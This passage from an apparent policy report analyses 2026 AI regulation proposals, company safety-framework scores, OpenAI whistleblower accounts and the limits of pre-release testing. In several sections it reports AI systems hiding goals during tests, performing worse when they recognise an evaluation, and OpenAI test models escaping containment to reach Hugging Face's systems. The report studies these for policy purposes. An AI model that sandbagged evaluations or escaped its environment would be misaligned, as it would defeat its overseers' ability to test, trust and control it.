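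The standards may be wrong, and a bad federal standard affects every developer at once, unlike a bad rule in one company's framework. If the law required a biological test that missed an important danger, a company that passed might see no reason to look further. A standard could also be too strict and delay a model that would help medical researchers.

Congress can reduce the first danger by treating the standard as a minimum, so that companies and states remain free to do more. The July FRONTIER Act would also make verifiers explain how they would keep their methods current, and verifiers could lose their licences if new technology made those methods obsolete. Delay is harder to avoid, especially if every model needs approval, because safe models then have to wait along with dangerous ones. Supporters have to argue that a few weeks' delay is justified to catch the rare model that could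 cause a disaster.

### Would developers move elsewhere?

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can control which AI abilities exist, because the knowledge is public and anyone can buy computing power. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, but thinks it is a mistake to assume they can regulate its development as easily.

A company that wanted to escape American rules on selling AI would have to give up its American customers. The July FRONTIER Act covers models that companies make available or use in interstate or foreign commerce, so moving the head office abroad would not be enough. American developers already follow European rules to sell in Europe.

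But a law about sales does little to stop a foreign company from developing a dangerous model for use elsewhere, and Americans could still download model weights published abroad. The Center for AI Safety suggests placing legal duties on chip designers, chip makers and cloud providers too, since developers can't build advanced models without their products. This would make it harder to move development beyond the reach of American law, though other countries might still supply what America withheld. Koonin's objection is therefore much stronger against limits on development than against standards for models sold in the United States.

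### Could the government misuse the power?

An official who can refuse to approve a model could use that power to punish a company that criticised the president, to favour a rival, or to demand changes in how the model answers political questions. Hashim thinks a fear of this kind lies behind Anthropic's draft, which he calls the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". The fear is reasonable after the export controls of June 2026. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the new regulator would be led by an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, which would give the White House considerable influence over the job.

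Congress could put ordinary limits on the power to block a model. It could require officials to publish their reasons, let companies appeal, and set out what evidence justifies a block. The July FRONTIER Act would make the department consult the public before issuing regulations, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process.

Congress also has to decide when a judge should become involved. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need a court order to stop a model. A law could instead let officials suspend a model at once for a few weeks and then make them justify the decision in court. The case for acting first is that a wrongly delayed release costs the company some money and makes its customers wait, while nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. Officials could still abuse a short suspension, particularly if they renewed it, so this last objection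 remains serious even against a carefully written law.

### Stopping development altogether

Some people think even requiring approval before release would not be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

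Some proponents of binding standards argue that developers train AI systems without understanding them well enough to choose their goals. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could hide them during testing and then defeat any attempt to stop it. In most fields, engineers learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure could kill everyone. Even a regulator that checked models before release might be too late, because a system could escape while its developer was still training or testing it.

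Much depends on whether AI fails in small ways before it fails in a large one. The break-ins of 2026 exposed weaknesses without killing anyone, which gives some hope that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people can learn little from a weaker system's failures about a system clever enough to conceal its plans. If they are right, better tests would not solve the problem.

A halt would be hard to enforce. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban clusters of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities and restrict some kinds of AI research. Governments would have to watch for fairly small collections of hardware. At least the United States and China would have to join, because if only one country stopped, developers elsewhere could continue.

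Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department study whether AI could reach superintelligence and recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. Its options for preventing or managing superintelligence include nationalisation, which MIRI notes with approval in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

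A strict enough approval law could have almost the same effect as a ban. If no developer could show that a superintelligent system was safe, the regulator would never approve one. But new evidence or political pressure could change the regulator's decision. A permanent ban guards better against that pressure, but it would stay in force even if researchers later solved the problem. People can support both measures. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the September letter, which described its demands as a minimum.

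Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings may help show that the companies knew of the danger. The judge would still have to decide how much risk makes development unlawful, and no American statute specifies that level.

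## Are the promises precise, and are they kept?

The case for binding standards would be weaker if companies made exact promises and kept them. Since 2024, several research groups have scored companies' written commitments and their conduct to test whether they do. The wording comes first here, because no one can show that a company broke a promise too vague to rule anything out.

### How exact the frameworks are

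The most detailed study of the wording comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company looks for risks, how much risk it will accept, how it will reduce risk, and who makes the decisions. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework does not mention, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

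Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores measure how much of an ideal risk policy each company has put in writing, and how firmly, not how safe the company is. A company that sets its danger threshold far too high still earns credit for having one, and "we will" earns more than "we may" whether or not the company follows through. The ideal is also demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the one it adopted in February 2026.

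One of their criteria is that companies state how much risk they will accept, giving both the size of a harm and its probability. None of the twelve did so. OpenAI, for example, defines how large a severe harm is but does not say how likely one would have to be before it held a model back. A company willing to accept a one in a thousand chance of such harm every year could publish the same definition as a company that would accept only one in a million. In OpenAI's defence, nobody knows how to estimate such a probability well, so an exact number could still mean very little.

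That defence works less well for safeguards, because companies can measure some of them. A framework could require, for example, that attempts to jailbreak a model succeed less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% for setting such measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse.

Many of the promises leave the important decision for later. Many companies say they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Most also leave terms like "meaningful uplift" undefined. According to xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is material and unjustifiable. The company could therefore identify such a risk, leave the system running, and still keep its promise.

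Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. Anthropic had specified how often it would test its models, in both months and added computing power. The South Korean company Naver would test every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly external audit and had a management committee for AI risk. Since companies have already written these promises, at least some of the vagueness in other companies' frameworks is a choice.

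The 54% probably makes precision look a little easier than it is. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from the frontier can promise generously because it may never have to act on its promises. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI argues for stricter practice, and its criteria reflect that, though it is not a rival developer. It disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

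The gap between the typical company and the best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the companies' best practices combined scored 75%. AI companies could adopt risk committees and internal auditors, which banks have had for a long time. Even the best practices combined scored only 39% on deciding how much risk to accept and how to measure it, possibly because nobody has invented the methods companies need.

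### When the wording gets looser

Frameworks can also become less precise. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, it said only that it "may" notify the authorities, and it dropped the commitment to outside testing of safeguards.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, one danger threshold covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling its pace compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 kept the word "substantially" but dropped the example and the dates. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that might review the company's decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".

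Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might improve its practice while simplifying its public text. It might also have learned that an old threshold was badly chosen. But neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned from experience or weakened their commitments. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it at least published its reasons at length.

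### Scoring the White House commitments

Checking whether companies keep their promises is harder than checking how the promises are worded, because most of what matters happens inside the company. Wang and colleagues tried to check whether companies kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed about three times in four, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

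OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average of 53% is now a historical baseline because it predates the models and policies of the past two years.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that they found it had broken the promise. This distinction matters most for the commitment to protect model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for this commitment in their abstract but 23% in their table, because the table gives Palantir full marks and the text gives it zero. Both figures are low, but companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and they never promised to publish them. A company with strong security would score zero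 if it published nothing, just like a company with almost none.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security by describing their arrangements in general terms, such as who could access the model weights. Other companies could probably do the same without helping anyone steal them.

Some points were also too easy to earn. Eight companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-made sound and images, even though they made no models that produce either. Leaving those points out would lower the average from 53% to about 50%. All 16 companies earned a point for joining the same government consortium on AI safety. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The commitment was only to protect children, so the researchers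 gave credit for any constructive step.

Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, since sharing information with governments and other companies should involve something not already public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic keeps a page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. Outsiders can use the page to find what to check, though it does not prove the work was good.

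### The scorecard of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader assessment, in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts graded safety practices in general, and only some of the evidence concerns promises. A company can lose marks for its military contracts, or because its leaders did not endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence, even if it never promised anything on either subject. The panel includes campaigners for stricter rules, including the founder of Encode. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

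Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on another of the panel's findings, that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Openly withdrawing a promise is different from breaking one still in force.

The three studies produced these results for some of the best-known companies:

| Company | White House commitments supported by public evidence, end of 2024 | Strength of written safety framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
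|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The table's columns measure different things, so lower scores from left to right don't show a decline. OpenAI's 83% is the share of fairly loose promises for which it had published some evidence, while its 33% compares its framework with an ideal borrowed from nuclear power stations. The ranking of the companies also depends on what is being graded. Meta scores slightly higher than Google for its written framework because it commits more firmly to studying how a disaster might happen and to monitoring models after release. Google moves ahead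 when the graders also consider its research, testing and other practices.

### Missed deadlines and missing documents

Some promises are easy to check because they have a date or produce a document. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found six signatories that had still not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. xAI had only a draft in February and published its final version in August.

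By June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still could not find a framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). These are probably the clearest broken promises, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did, and the reviewers describe its approach as leaving safety to government guidance. Mistral has also signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give the AI Office a framework, so regulators may have one that the public has not seen.

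It is much harder to check whether the other signatories follow what they published. The institute recorded that most of the policies in Anthropic's framework were fully in operation, but it relied on Anthropic's own answer to the survey. It recorded the same for Meta. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still putting their frameworks into practice.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing its test results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a card in August. The draft framework had also contained specific danger thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version. That version scored 75% for its commitment to public disclosure, one of the highest scores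 of the twelve, so a score for wording can be a poor guide to what a company does.

Other companies have published model cards late or argued that none was due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both explanations may be reasonable, but they depend on terms the companies define themselves. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, and calling the release experimental did not change any risk to them. A large developer that did the same now might face a fine under California's law.

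Promises to share information privately are almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to tell each other about serious vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it concerned. The companies may have kept this promise very well, but the report gives too little detail to confirm it. In 2023 OpenAI also promised the White House that it would work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments, but it later told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

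### The warnings at OpenAI

Outsiders cannot tell from documents whether a company tested a model carefully enough. Much of what they know about this comes from employees, and the most important example concerns the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) appeared on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord. According to emails seen by the newspaper, two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no further security measures.

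The newspaper also spoke to outside security researchers, who had found bugs that let them see OpenAI employees' internal communications. Other bugs would have given them access to the company's code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers said OpenAI at first ignored their reports.

杨 (2026) reports OpenAI's reply in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI had staff warnings before its AI lost control, but executives chose to ignore them"), a Chinese account of the article. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company had always been committed to safety and took every report seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising concerns and acted at once when outside researchers reported a vulnerability. He also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some development work and was strengthening the environments in which it trains and tests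 models.

His answer conflicts with the researchers' account of how OpenAI treated their reports, and it does not settle what the executives told the two employees. The emails are stronger evidence of that than either side's later statements, because they date from before anyone knew how the tests would end. The claim that no new measures followed rests on the word of the employees, who spoke anonymously.

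It is hard to identify which written promise the executives would have broken. OpenAI had promised to test its models, and it was testing them. Its framework sets no minimum time for testing, and its strictest requirements during development applied only to models at the Critical level. A company can therefore rush its tests, supervise them poorly, and still truthfully say that it tested the model before release.

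Around the same time, on 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. This would help if earlier warnings had failed to reach the right people, but it would help less with the warnings the newspaper described, because those had already reached top executives.

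### What former employees add

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, where he helped draft its risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. In an October article for *The Atlantic*, he explained his resignation. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) ("Former employee says OpenAI takes risk too lightly") summarises his complaint that the company rushed from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. He wants AI companies to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) also reports his view that a culture of rapid development makes failures more likely.

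Robinson had inside knowledge of the framework and the safety reports, so his opinion carries weight. But the published accounts of his article describe a culture without identifying a particular clause that OpenAI broke. A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying that the company and its rivals were letting competition override safety.

Employees can also risk their jobs by speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and they fear it may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this, saying it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has not abandoned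 the commitment.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these accounts is right. Either way, employees who believe they will be fired for criticism are less likely to report a broken promise, so few public complaints may reflect either careful management or fear among staff. The Future of Life Institute raised a similar concern about Meta. It thought the company's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

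### Whether the promises changed anything

These methods all compare what a company does with its promises or with somebody's idea of good practice, but they don't show what the company would have done if it had promised nothing.

A company may hire people to attack its models because a public jailbreak would embarrass it in front of customers. It would earn the point for red-teaming even if it would have done the same without signing anything. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies described what their models could do, which is unsurprising because companies also do this to sell them. The researchers recommended that future commitments require each company to report after about six months on what it had done, and especially on whether it was doing anything differently.

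The seven companies that signed the White House commitments first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had started with the leading developers, and several of them already had large safety teams.

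The Seoul commitments provide somewhat better evidence, because they had a deadline and some companies did not sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so the pledge cannot have caused those. But nine more companies had published one by March 2025, the month after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had not published one by June 2026. This suggests that a public promise with a deadline led some companies to write a framework.

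Even this comparison is rough, because two Chinese companies work under different laws and pressures from most signatories, and European rules requiring frameworks were already on the way. Six signatories also published nothing. The comparison covers only published frameworks, so it does not show whether Cohere or Naver ran any tests they would otherwise have skipped.

To find that out, a researcher would need internal company records showing when managers approved a safeguard, what it cost, and whether they delayed a release for it. The most informative cases are those in which keeping a promise conflicted with a company's commercial interests, because without such a conflict the company may have acted the same way with no framework. The emails at OpenAI are a rare public example of such a record, and they show that OpenAI put its release schedule first. But they became public because something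 went wrong, and there may be unpublished emails in which an executive agreed to wait.

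## Can testing before release show that a model is dangerous?

OpenAI's executives chose speed over closer monitoring of their tests, but a slower and more careful company's tests could also miss a danger. Nearly every promise in a safety framework takes effect only after somebody notices that a model has become dangerous. If nobody does, the company can release the model without breaking any of its promises.

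### What success and failure prove

If a model guides a tester through a difficult laboratory procedure, it has the ability to do so, even if it fails in later tests. If its guidance is poor, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, perhaps because they asked badly or didn't give the model a tool it needed. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

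A model's success on a test proves only the ability that the test measured, which may not be the one that matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, discusses this problem. Many standard tests use multiple-choice questions, and a model can sometimes find the right answer through a shortcut. A high score on virology questions might therefore overstate how much a model could help someone working in a laboratory.

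### How much danger remains after a clean result

Suppose companies have built 100 new models, 10 of which could help a novice make a biological weapon. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All models | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The test clears 83 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore about 2.4%, about a quarter of the 10% chance before the test. But if companies release ten of the cleared models, the chance that at least one is dangerous is a little over one in five.

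The general formula is

remaining probability = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

where *p* is the share of models that were dangerous to begin with, *m* is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and *c* is the share of harmless models that it clears. In the example, this gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), which is again 2.4%.

The chance that a cleared model is dangerous depends heavily on *p*, the share of all models that are dangerous. If half of the models were dangerous, the same test would miss 10 of the 50 dangerous ones and clear 45 of the 50 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model was dangerous would rise to 18%, even though the test's error rates had not changed. As models become more capable, and so more likely to be dangerous, a clean result from an old test becomes less reassuring.

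A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If it also caught 80% of the dangerous models that reached it, the remaining risk would fall to about 0.5%. But if both tests missed the same two models for the same reason, for instance because neither team of testers had good enough software, the second test would remove only harmless models.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. To measure how many dangerous models a test misses, researchers would need a collection of models they already knew were dangerous. This is one reason none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored states an acceptable probability of harm. Even if a company could calculate that a model had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, it would still have to decide for itself whether that was low enough.

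### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

A flag can be as hard to interpret as a clean result. In the example, 8 of the 17 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model is about as likely to be dangerous as not. Anthropic described a more extreme version of this problem in February 2026. Its models had learned enough biology to succeed at most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But success on those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

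A test that flags nearly every new model will rarely miss a dangerous one, but the company learns very little from it, because harmless models get the same result. Anthropic's quick biology tests were useful while models mostly failed them, but they had become something like this.

Anthropic responded by adding the safeguards, as if the doubtful models had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did much the same in 2025, releasing models with extra protection because testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic found the cost of its safeguards reasonable, so its choice gives little idea of what a company would do if the safeguards were very expensive or did not exist yet.

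Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. It found those results ambiguous too, and complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it may well have meant one that appeared six days earlier with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic.

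### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

That trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

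The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology training. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

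AI made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would have missed a doubling 64% of the time, compared with 20% in the invented example above. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been, and also with AI raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

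Some of the other measurements favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also recorded how far people got through each task, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

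Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it probably rules out a very large effect for the models of that summer.

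The participants' records suggest some reasons why those models helped so little, even though they were already beating experts on written biology tests. On one task the models often gave wrong information, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Much laboratory work also depends on seeing how somebody does it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

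The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a determined group could spend more than eight weeks, and might be much better at getting useful answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models also changed during the trial. The AI group got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so they had little time to benefit from either. Although the trial was careful, the models it tested were already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. By July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger model.

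A company that releases a model every few months cannot run such a trial on each one. It could check its quick tests against an occasional trial, and this trial suggests that the quick tests in 2025 overstated how much a novice would gain. A similar trial with current models might give a different result. It would also not settle whether a 1.4-fold improvement counts as "meaningful" assistance, because OpenAI's framework sets no numerical threshold.

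### Models that recognise a test, and tools that improve later

Testing also becomes less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In some experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also note that such findings may not carry over to ordinary use.

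If they do carry over, repeated testing will help less than the earlier calculation suggests. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the tests will tend to fail together. More capable models are presumably also better at noticing that they are being tested, so the tests would fail most often on the models that matter most.

A second limit is that a test measures a model together with the software and computing power that the testers gave it. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Outsiders can also build better tools around a model that is already on sale. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, introduced since their trial, that make far fewer errors with genetic sequences.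 A model that could not help a novice when it was tested might be able to do so months later, even if its developer had not changed it.

Small changes to a model can also cause errors that standard tests miss. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

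Companies can deal with some of this by testing again after release. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when a new danger appears. It can't do either once people have downloaded the weights, so a pre-release test that finds no danger has to be much more trustworthy for an open model.

### When the harm comes before the release decision

A model can also be dangerous while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test reached systems outside the company, including Hugging Face's, before anyone had decided whether to release them. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published by OpenAI, the main cause was a research model meant only for internal use.

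Even a flawless test at release would not have prevented this, because it would have come too late. If the company never meant to release that model, the test might not have happened at all. A law requiring official approval before release would not have prevented this either, however strict its standard.

The incident also showed that testing can itself be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. Testers often do this to see a model's full abilities, but a test becomes more dangerous as it gets better at drawing out a dangerous ability. A law that required more testing before release could therefore increase the risk, unless it also set standards for how securely companies ran the tests.

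Laboratories that receive an unknown and possibly dangerous germ handle it under strict containment until they have identified it. An AI company could likewise assume, before the first test, that a new model is as capable as it could plausibly be. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, the company would normally have to test a model to learn that it had reached the Critical level and needed the strictest safeguards.

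The earlier tests had some value, however. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. Its models had already been getting out of their test environments, so the company had evidence of the danger before anyone outside was harmed. Giving someone the authority to stop the work when the warnings appeared would have helped more than better tests.

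### Whether the law reaches internal use

Rules for ordinary products usually assume that the danger to the public begins when a company sells the product. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws make the same assumption. But companies also use their models internally, often with fewer restrictions than customers face and with access to the company's own code. By the time of their paper, Anthropic's chief executive had said that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

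One analysis covers four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the European AI Act with its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Under the federal bill, the government could enforce the rules only when a company released a system to outsiders, so a model that stayed inside the company would have escaped enforcement no matter what it could do.

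California's law covers internal use, and companies must send the state confidential summaries of the risks every quarter. But some of the duties depend on how "extensively" a company uses a model, and the law doesn't define the word. It also doesn't say which changes to a model would require a new assessment between reports, even though internal models can change from week to week without the version numbers and launch dates that mark a public release. In Europe, companies must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they decide for themselves what counts as material.

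Regulators also have trouble finding out how companies use models internally. Once a model is public, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but internal use gets none of this outside scrutiny. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know that there was something to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see live monitoring data.

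*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act, despite its product-safety language, may apply to models that a company never releases to the public. The Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), although similar incidents in future might not be. OpenAI did inform the European AI Office. California's law would probably not have required a report, and under either law a report comes after the harm.

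A rule has to apply earlier to prevent the harm. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. This would close much of the gap, but it raises the question of what counts as use. OpenAI's models caused harm during an evaluation, so a rule that exempted testing would not have covered them. But if testing counted as use, the rule would be impossible to follow, because each test would require an earlier one.

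Researchers also make many versions of a model, most of them unremarkable, and requiring permission for each one would badly slow their work, including research on safety. A lighter approach would be to set a security standard for the facilities where companies train and test their most capable models. Inspectors could check a facility, and the company could then experiment inside it without asking permission for every version.

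Release would remain a sensible point for checking dangers that come from customers, such as a novice who wants help with a virus.

### The case for testing

Testing is still useful. Even the imperfect test in the example reduced the risk from 10% to 2.4%. The biology results of 2025 persuaded several companies to add safeguards they might otherwise have left out, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking abilities in OpenAI's newest models that an earlier one had lacked. Positive results like these are the most trustworthy kind because they don't depend on guessing what the testers might have missed. OpenAI also slowed some of its development work after the Hugging Face incident, which it might not have done in response to a theoretical argument.

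Tests can also improve. Hong and colleagues learned more by recording each step of a task than by asking only whether people finished, and whoever plans the next trial will have a much better idea of how many participants it needs. But testing has to keep up with progress in the models, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year.

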